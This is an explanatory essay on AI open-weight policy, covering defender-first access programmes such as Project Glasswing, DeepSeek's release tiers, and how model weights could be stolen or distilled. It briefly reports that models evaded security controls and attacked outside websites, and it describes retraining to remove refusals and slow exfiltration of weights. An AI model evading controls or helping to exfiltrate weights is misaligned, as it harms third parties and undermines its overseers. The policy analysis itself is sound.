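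Biological attacks are a harder test of this policy. Alexander notes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that even two deaths from an AI-assisted attack would make governments panic. He thinks the strongest objection is that attacks are rare and AI is advancing fast, so there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. If serious attempts occur at random about once every two years, and AI takes a year to go from mild to catastrophic ability, the chance of no attempt, and so no warning, during that year is about 61 per cent. Alexander thinks AI would also make attempts more frequent, and that the hacking alone would alarm people enough.

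Even if the warning arrives, a ban will not remove the copies people already have, including copies of the model that caused the harm. Waiting is therefore safe only if society can indefinitely tolerate the most capable model published before the ban.

### No recall

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that developers who release a model's weights can no longer revoke access, update its safeguards or prevent misuse (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Even if the developer has trained the model to refuse to hack, Alexander writes, anyone can download it and retrain it to hack. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), thinks an AGI's safeguards would effectively be gone once it was widely available, whether through deliberate release or a breach.

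Because release is permanent, a developer that is unsure of the consequences has a reason to wait even when release looks better on average. In the earlier example, theft is certain, *H* is 100 and *h* is 40. If *k* is equally likely to be 10 or 90, immediate release causes harm of either 50 or 130. The average is 90, which is less than the 100 under secrecy. But a developer that can first find out the value of *k* will publish only if it is 10. The harm is then 50 if it publishes and 100 if it does not, an average of 75. Waiting is better than immediate release as long as the delay adds less than 15 to the average harm.

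Advocates of release can answer that secrecy may do permanent damage too. A thief's victims don't get back what they lose while release is delayed, and an owner may use its time as sole holder of the code to make itself impossible to remove. The developer may also learn little by waiting, since its own tests won't show everything that millions of strangers might try. And if thieves are likely to put the weights online soon anyway, being able to recall them is worth less.

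In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, compared publishing an AGI's algorithms and parameters to publishing the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He suggested that anyone who thinks the sequence obviously shouldn't be published should think twice about publishing the AGI. One reader replied that the US National Institutes of Health already publishes the smallpox genome, and that this is good because it helps research. On that view, society should control dangerous materials more than knowledge. Another reader thought publishing the genome was a mistake.

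The smallpox example shows that the answer to Bengio's question isn't obvious, not that publishing an AGI would be safe. Someone with the genome still needs a laboratory, materials and considerable skill to make the virus. Source code is like the genome in this respect, while weights are closer to the finished virus. Bengio does not oppose all publication. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that open weights were not a black-and-white matter and that they speed up research, including safety research.

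### Anthropic's position

Anthropic's leaders accept much of the case against release but do not want governments to ban open-weight models. They said so in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of stealing American research through distillation.

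In a statement by Amodei, Anthropic said that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. He argues that this danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights, and that the worst model might be one it trains in secret for its army. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and AIs that do not do what their developers intend. He says open-weight models may carry more of these risks, partly because developers can hardly monitor their use. But he thinks forbidding American businesses to use them would achieve little, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

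Amodei wants tighter controls on the sale of powerful chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejects the open letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He writes that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants testers to settle such questions before release, and thinks researchers may yet find ways to make open-weight models safer.

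Anthropic sells access to closed models, so its leaders have a commercial interest in strict rules for open ones. Axios reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say extra scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competition. The Next Web also found Anthropic inconsistent. When the American government restricted two of the company's models in June 2026, Anthropic objected that other models already offered the same capability. The signatories of the open letter argued similarly in July that restrictions take a capability away only from people who obey them.

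Alexander complains that Anthropic's support for harmless open-weight models does not answer the difficult question, because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. An AGI would almost certainly have such abilities, so Amodei's praise for harmless models would not apply to it. His proposed tests might well lead a government to forbid its release, but he concedes that testing would be effective only if it were global and included China. A single capable developer outside the scheme could still publish an AGI.

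## The case for giving defenders the model first

A developer could also give an AGI to defenders before anyone else. Supporters of this approach, often called differential access, deny premise 4, that only public release can equip the defenders. They only have to show that developers can keep an AGI from attackers long enough for defenders to benefit from the head start, not that they can do so forever.

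### The adaptation buffer

The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but once somebody has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that nobody can therefore keep a dangerous level of ability from criminals and terrorists indefinitely. She says that work which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. A permanent ban on a level of AI ability would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

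Toner accepts that a single attack could be catastrophic, so she doesn't conclude that developers should publish everything at once. She describes the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer can be longer than the defenders' head start because it begins when people can clearly foresee a capability, while the head start begins only when defenders have it.

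Many of the preparations she suggests need no AI, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning how an economy would recover from a major cyberattack, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. This matters most for biological attacks, where a year spent stockpiling masks helps even if the model gives defenders no antidote.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay when a capability becomes widely available, and researchers can forecast the capability earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices make a biological weapon. If a developer published the first AGI on the day it was finished, the buffer would be only the warning people had before that day.

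She acknowledges that the strategy may fail. The buffer may be too short, the preparations may be too difficult, or somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse, and is less hopeful that adaptation would protect people from AIs that escape human control.

### How a developer can favour defenders

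Developers have tried four methods, sometimes in combination.

- They give the model to chosen organisations. The developer picks organisations whose software many others depend on, checks their security, and lets them search their own code for flaws before the model's general release.
- They relax safeguards for verified security workers. A model normally refuses requests that look like hacking. A worker proves who they are and what the work is for, and the developer then permits more on that account.
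- They warn the people affected. The developer looks for flaws in other people's systems, reports them privately, and releases the model after the owners have had time to act.
- They release a version with weaker offensive skills. The developer removes some of the model's ability to attack before the public gets it.

Releasing a weakened version withholds a tool from attackers, but defenders gain an advantage only if they can get the full version some other way. A warning helps the owner of the faulty system, but a hospital attacked a year later may need the model itself.

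### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began the best-documented trial of selective access on 7 April 2026, with its model Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026). The company had concluded that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead of releasing it publicly, Anthropic offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Willison (2026) supported the restriction on the day it was announced, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

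About 50 partners had access to the model at first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

The model found flaws much faster than people could repair them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious. Human reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those and judged 90.6 per cent to be real, though only 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic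 had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

By October the totals were far larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source code found 5,500 more. More than 33,000 of them were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partners' figures came from only 33 organisations and that developers had issued over 9,300 patches. If each patch fixed one flaw, developers had fixed about 7 per cent of the total, and at most about 28 per cent of the serious flaws. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, but outsiders can't check the partners' reports.

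Outsiders can check more of the open-source work because Anthropic publishes a ledger of it. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck analysed the 2 November ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings and had made 7,349 of them public. After excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, 5,276 public findings remained, and Anthropic listed 217 of these (about 4 per cent) as fixed. It had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes.

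The ledger probably misses some repairs, since maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. Garrity has traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice as many as it lists as fixed. He has found evidence of attackers exploiting only two of them, which he takes as a reason to doubt that the flaws are very dangerous. But the number would also be low if the head start had worked, because defenders would have repaired flaws before attackers found them.

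Other critics doubt the project's premise. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it while withholding the details. If he is right, the restriction achieves little, because attackers can use the other models. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated multistep attacks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses as tests, which is some evidence against him. But carrying out a whole attack is a different skill from finding a flaw, and other models may be closer to Mythos at finding flaws.

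### Looser safeguards for verified workers

In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had let security workers use less capable models with fewer refusals. All three tiers of the new programme include a newer Mythos model.

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Applicants must verify their identity, and open-source maintainers and individual researchers may apply.
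- Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, to see whether the defences work. Only organisations may apply, and they must use logins that resist phishing.
- Specialized Access removes almost all restrictions, for tests of systems such as power grids, flight control and transfers between banks. Anthropic vets applicants together with the American government, and existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

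People outside the programme can still use Anthropic's public models to find and repair flaws in their own code, with the usual safeguards on.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, which the security site Anti-Abuse says gives defenders access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for specialised security work. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, after classing it as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability under its own safety rules. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI says it will loosen the safeguards for more defenders through Daybreak.

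These programmes treat users of the same model differently, so the developer has to judge people as well as requests. A request to test whether a flaw is exploitable looks much the same whether it comes from a hospital's security team or a gang. Safeguards that are too strict stop defenders in an emergency, as when closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack on it. Verification could prevent this, but only for people who applied before they needed help.

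### The Chinese developers change course

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't relax or tighten safeguards for particular users, so it has to favour defenders before release. Chinese companies have published many of the most capable open-weight models with few restrictions. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference to encourage open source, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

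By November several of these companies had become more cautious, according to the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson. Z.AI reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

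Leaving material about attacks out of a model's training can weaken its offensive skills. This should last longer than training the model to refuse, because the model will have less offensive skill even if someone removes its refusals. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, considers it a good balance between cost and effectiveness but says no method removes the risk completely. It would probably be less effective with an AGI, because a system that can do most intellectual work could presumably learn to attack computers from ordinary textbooks on programming and networks if its new owner asked it to.

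The restrictions by Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba came after China's commerce ministry proposed, in the autumn of 2026, to ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also limit the use abroad of language models that officials consider "world-leading". Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly regards these abilities as strategic assets. A ban meant to protect such assets would keep the models from foreign defenders as well as foreign attackers, while Chinese organisations might still have them.

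DeepSeek, whose free models had made it famous, set out its own conditions on 3 December. AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* gives the document's English title as "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary". The company will assess each model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* lists three levels:

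- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek may publish their weights.
- L2 models match or surpass the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the best in the world. DeepSeek must compare their risks with its "red lines", reduce those risks, test the models without safeguards, and give explicit approval before it publishes the weights. It must also consider a staged release.
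- L3 models match or surpass the best in the world. DeepSeek may not publish their weights unless it can show, and record internally, an adequate margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that DeepSeek applies the levels separately to each area of risk, so a model with average scores overall could still be L3 for hacking. Approval to offer a model on DeepSeek's own computers does not include approval to publish its weights. According to Inc. Russia, the company may delay a model that fails the test for publication, substitute another version or limit some of its abilities.

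The first AGI would be at L3 by definition, so under this policy DeepSeek would keep the weights unless it could justify publishing them. But the company makes that judgement itself, and Actualno reports it as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion that is only beginning. The lower levels also depend on what competitors do. Suppose DeepSeek holds back an L2 model because it is good at hacking, and a rival then publishes a slightly better one. DeepSeek's model drops to L1, and the company may publish it although it is no less dangerous. That is reasonable if attackers would use the rival's model anyway, but it lets the least cautious developer set the standard for the rest.

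In July DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that even the most powerful models would be open. The new policy is at least a retreat from that unconditional promise, though DeepSeek has not said that it will close any particular model.

### Who chooses the defenders?

Anthropic chose its own partners, and many of the first were large American companies. It declined to name the second group when it added them in June, Quartz (2026) reported. A company in this position could favour its customers or leave out a competitor that needs protection just as much. Outsiders can hardly judge the choice without a list of partners.

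Governments can also cut off defenders' access to a model. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. A defender that relied on those models for its security would have had to replace them immediately, a risk that defenders do not face with downloaded weights.

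Proponents can reply that the choice is not arbitrary. Anthropic looked for organisations whose failure would hurt the most people, and required them to meet its security standards. A developer can also add people it wrongly left out, but it can't take published weights back from attackers. This is a good answer to complaints about particular omissions, but it doesn't remove the worry that nobody can check the owner of an AGI, who would still control it and decide who could use it to defend themselves.

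### Small maintainers and poorer countries

Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 member organisations after the June expansion, at most one for every thousand on that estimate. Cost was another barrier. Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits for participants, but it listed Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced.

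Proponents answer that people can benefit without having the model. Mozilla says it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. A clinic in a poor country gets the repaired version free, but benefits only if it can install updates. The clinic gets no such help with its own badly configured network, or with a records system that a local firm wrote for it.

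The earlier algebra shows how much coverage matters. Let *c* be the share of potential harm that occurs where the chosen defenders can protect people. If none of them lets the AGI out, the average harm from a private thief is

*q*[*ch* + (1 − *c*)*H*].

If theft is certain, and with the same invented numbers (*H* = 100, *h* = 40 and *k* = 30), this comes to 100 − 60*c*, compared with 70 for public release. Giving the AGI to defenders first is better if they cover more than half of the potential harm. If *k* is only 10, public release comes to 50, and defenders must cover more than five-sixths. Two hundred well-chosen organisations might cover much of the harm, because so many people use their software, but nobody has measured the share.

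Small maintainers may also get more reports than they can use. Anthropic now offers a free service called OSS Scanner, which runs its strongest models over important open-source code and sends the results to maintainers without human review. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine were still undecided. Volunteers get the model's findings, but they have to do the checking that security firms did for the earlier reports.

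Countries outside the American programmes have relied partly on Chinese open-weight models. AiF notes that many Russian companies build their products on these models and would have less choice if developers stopped releasing the strongest ones, although they could keep using the versions they already have.

### When patches are slow

Finding flaws early protects users only after someone fixes them and the users install the fixes. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. In June, it said it expected many other companies to have equally capable models within six to twelve months. At the rate of 15 fixes in eight weeks, maintainers would barely reduce the ledger's backlog in that time.

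Anthropic has responded partly by shortening its disclosure deadlines. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 the company will make serious flaws public 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. It will allow 45 days for other flaws, and will agree to longer periods for software that is hard to update. Anthropic says other people's models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw reported in secret no longer stays secret for months. The many duplicates in its ledger are consistent with this. If defenders keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar models will find them too, and the defenders' head start is worth less than its length in months suggests.

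The best reply is that slow patching is not a reason for public release, because maintainers would face the same queue of repairs and attackers could start exploiting the unrepaired flaws at once. Release might bring in more people to write patches, but the developer can have the model write them, and many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview for this. They also use it to check new software before anyone installs it, which avoids the need for a patch. Companies that own their code can patch faster than volunteers. Customers of a separate Anthropic product used a less capable public model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

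Defenders can also use the head start for measures that do not depend on any particular patch, such as two-step login and safer default settings. It therefore helps even when many repairs are waiting, but much less than one would expect from the number of flaws found.

### When restricted access fails

Every additional member gives attackers another way in. Suppose each of 200 organisations has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing control of an account to a criminal. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one organisation loses an account in a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87 per cent. Extending access to the small maintainers who need it would raise that probability further.

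Proponents can accept this figure because a stolen account is much less harmful than a published model. Members send requests to a model on computers that the developer or its cloud providers control, and do not receive the weights. The developer can watch for suspicious requests and close the account, so a thief may have hours or days of use instead of a permanent copy. However, with an AGI, a few hours might be enough to do serious damage, and the least restricted accounts would be the most attractive to steal.

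A successful search leaves the developer, its reviewers and the maintainers with a list of serious, unrepaired flaws. Attackers who steal that list may not need the model, because they have the most useful part of its work. Developers can limit the damage by giving each maintainer only the reports about their own software, but someone still has to hold the whole list.

Restrictions on users also do not restrain the model itself. Ding and Anderson write that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported models that had evaded security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. Better isolation during testing may prevent some of these incidents. Verification and monitoring do not help against a thief who copies the weights from the developer, and such a theft would end the defenders' head start.

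## How soon AGI code would be stolen

Giving defenders an AGI before anyone else requires keeping it from thieves for a while, and premise 1 implies that nobody can. Epiphany predicted that thieves would have the code the day after it existed. Past espionage against AI companies suggests that a capable government could probably steal an AGI, but it gives little reason to expect the theft within a day.

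### What a thief has to carry

A model with 2.8 trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 1.4 terabytes. That is too big for many thumb drives, although Zuckerberg's argument about theft assumed a model that would fit on one. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 31 hours. An intruder who slowed the transfer to 1 megabit a second to avoid notice would need about 130 days.

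*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, treats this size as an advantage for the owner, who can watch for very large transfers. The owner can also let staff use a model through an interface that never hands over the file, since few jobs require a full copy. But RAND notes that most intruders who are skilled and persistent, such as those who work for states, stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. Such an intruder could spend 130 days copying the file.

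These precautions work only if the company knows where all its copies are. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, expected developers to move their weights into data centres, but said some still kept them on researchers' own machines and laptops. A thief who finds a copy on a laptop can avoid the best-guarded computers.

Besides computers, the thief needs a description of the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND thinks a thief might work out the architecture from the weights. The description is also small enough to leave the building "in the mind of an engineer".

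Much the same is true of training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that some fit in a few lines of code, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give one away. A company can secure its weights in one place, but its methods are spread across documents, messages, laptops and people's memories. The main defence is to divide the work so that few employees know all of it, which makes research slower and less pleasant.

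According to the same report, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who stole two years' worth of methods could train a comparable model with an eighth of the computing. Premise 1 is most plausible for know-how, which might leak before the AGI is finished. However, an eighth of the computing behind a leading model is still far more than a volunteer or an ordinary criminal gang can buy.

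### Which attackers a company can keep out

RAND sorts attackers into five groups by their money, skill and staff, and defines a security level for each. A company at a given level should be able to stop the corresponding group and all weaker ones.

- Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs.
- Level 2 is meant to stop professional hackers who take whatever opportunities they find.
- Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
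- Level 4 is meant to stop the ordinary operations of leading intelligence agencies and other state-backed groups.
- Level 5 is meant to stop the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The differences between the groups are large. For example, RAND gives an amateur less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, and the most capable states more than an 80 per cent chance. These are experts' rough judgements about one attempt against an average technology company with basic security. A successful attempt only gets the attacker closer to the weights, so the figures are not the chance of stealing them. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and RAND lists 38 methods, including bribery, extortion and getting an accomplice hired.

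On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, also told the Financial Times on the record that neither fully meets level 3. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that Anthropic admitted in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. Anthropic believed that no leading developer had yet reached the required level. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness, so this admission is probably better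 evidence than the anonymous estimate. Anthropic also said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights.

Rosen says that stopping a state would require the companies to cut systems off from outside networks, check their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access. This would slow their research. RAND wrote in 2024 that some of the measures needed against the most capable states were not yet feasible.

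If the reported security level is right, a government is much more likely than a gang to steal the first AGI, and it has more reason to keep the files to itself. The most likely theft is therefore one where the thief keeps the files private. That favours early release, but downloaded copies help least against governments.

### Two prosecutions

The best-documented case of an insider stealing AI secrets is Linwei Ding's. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019. According to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, prosecutors showed at trial that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Over the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer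 of one Chinese start-up and founded another. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting his own company, an intern used his identity card to make it look as if he was at Google's office (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*).

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions in August because the prosecution had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains. He left the trade-secret convictions in place and on 1 September sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought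 too lenient. Ding is appealing. In October the American government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

Ding's case supports part of premise 1, because it shows that insiders can steal for a long time unnoticed. As an employee of one of the world's richest technology companies, he copied its secrets for nearly a year, and prosecutors did not charge him until March 2024, almost two years after his first upload. But he took plans for building and running an AI supercomputer, and nobody accused him of taking a finished model, so his case doesn't show how quickly an insider could steal an AGI's weights. Someone with the plans he took would still have to obtain the chips, build the machine and train a model on it.

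A more recent case has not reached a verdict. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, behind a television in an executive conference room. Nine days later, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, prosecutors say their evidence includes surveillance footage of him near the room and a similar device in his bag. They charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison.

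Prosecutors also claim that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI project. Their complaint does not accuse him of spying, and they have said that he may have wanted to help his own business, a foreign government or both (The Straits Times, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). His lawyer told reporters that the allegations seemed wholly out of character and stressed that he was not charged with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent (The National, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, 2026). A judge refused bail in October, but Alfozan was free on bond by 25 November (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

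OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly obtained weights, source code or customer data (The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*). Even if all the prosecutors' allegations are true, whoever planted the recorder was trying to record conversations. The recorder could have picked up plans and perhaps a training method, but it could not have copied 1.4 terabytes of weights from another computer.

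### Warnings from inside

In November 2026 Reuters published an investigation, carried by NDTV, based partly on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said that staff began raising concerns about theft with leaders and the board before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository was large and confusing, which may once have discouraged intruders, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

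In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, then its best model. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only message channels open to the whole company. That year a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, warned in an internal memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology.

More intrusions followed in 2026. The security firm Hacktron AI said three of its researchers used one of Anthropic's models in July to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there into internal systems, including the shared repository. In October another start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had got into Anthropic's systems and read channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the intruders had reached data including business contacts and basic account records.

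None of these intruders is known to have taken a leading model's weights. OpenAI says the shared repository does not contain them, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. In August, OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux also moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. Still, three researchers at a small company got far into OpenAI's systems with a commercially available AI model. As models improve, outsiders may need less skill to get as far, unless companies use the same models to find and fix the weaknesses first.

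### Would anyone know?

Around 1 October 2026, Reuters reported that few thefts of model weights are known. By early 2024, RAND had counted one case, or arguably two, of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. If weights were as easy to steal as commercial software is to pirate, there would probably be more known cases.

But the list would also be short if spies were good at hiding their thefts. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief can run stolen weights in its own data centre without giving the owner any sign. The owner may find out and say nothing, to protect an investigation or its share price. A government that discovers the theft by spying on the thief may also keep quiet, because an announcement would reveal its source.

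The short public record of model thefts is decent evidence against constant, careless theft, but weak evidence against a few quiet thefts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each theft has a 10 per cent chance of becoming public. If states had stolen five leading models, there would be a 59 per cent chance that none of the thefts had become public. If they had stolen thirty, the chance would be only 4 per cent.

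The public record is stronger evidence about leaks than about secret thefts, because leaks are public by definition. Few of the leading closed models have leaked so far. If governments have stolen any, they have apparently kept them to themselves.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can gain some of a model's ability without breaking into anything, by training its own model on the first model's answers. This is called distillation, and RAND includes it among its 38 methods of attack. A billion tokens of answers would cost $125,000 at the price Anthropic listed for Mythos Preview. By comparison, RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4. The rival would still have to pay for its own training, but it would save much of the cost of working out what to teach its model.

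American developers say that Chinese companies distil their models on a large scale. In September 2026 the developers warned the authorities that the methods had become more sophisticated (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). A developer may be able to stop direct attacks fairly simply, for example by closing accounts that send suspicious questions. It is much less likely to stop a rival from buying other customers' conversations with the model, because the rival never contacts the developer.

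In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, meaning trained on their outputs. In a paper in Nature later that year, DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers that their R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that some of its training data, like that of most models, came from a web that already contained AI-written text. Outsiders can seldom settle such disputes, since two models that give similar answers may both have learned from the same websites rather than one from the other.

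Distillation gives a rival less than theft does. The copy usually learns only what the rival thought to ask about, and the rival needs a reasonably good model to start with. The rival also needs the original's outputs, so nobody outside can distil an AGI that its developer runs only for its own staff. If the developer gives 200 organisations access, it can watch those accounts closely, but one of them could still sell or leak its conversations. The risk grows with every customer, so a developer that sells an AGI to millions of people should expect rivals to approach the AGI's abilities over some months, even if no one steals the weights.

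### Stolen eventually and stolen tomorrow

Secrecy can be useful even if determined spies will succeed in the end, as a simple model shows. Suppose that a developer has a 5 per cent chance each month of having its AGI's weights stolen. This figure is only illustrative, because nobody has the data to estimate the real one.

If the chance of theft is 5 per cent a month, the weights stay secret for an average of 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 months. The chance that someone steals them is about 1 in 600 on the first day and 99.8 per cent within ten years.

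Competition shortens the time before a theft. If five developers each have an AGI and each independently runs a 5 per cent monthly risk of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a given month is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 22.6 per cent. The first theft then comes after about 4.4 months on average. A developer with good security can do little about this if the other four are careless.

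The risks probably aren't independent, because a method that works against one company may work against the others. If the same attack succeeded against all five in the same month, the average time until a theft would return to 20 months, but the thief would steal from all five at once. The monthly risk would also change over time. It might jump when a developer announced an AGI and intelligence agencies made stealing it a priority, and fall if the developer then moved the weights to an isolated site.

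Epiphany's "next day" is realistic if a thief is already inside the developer's network when training finishes. An intruder with a fast connection could then copy the weights in a day or two. If there were a 30 per cent chance of this, and otherwise the same 5 per cent monthly risk, the average delay would still be 14 months, but three times in ten the developer would have almost no head start. Developers can reduce this risk by searching their networks thoroughly before a major training run ends, though they might miss the most skilled intruders.

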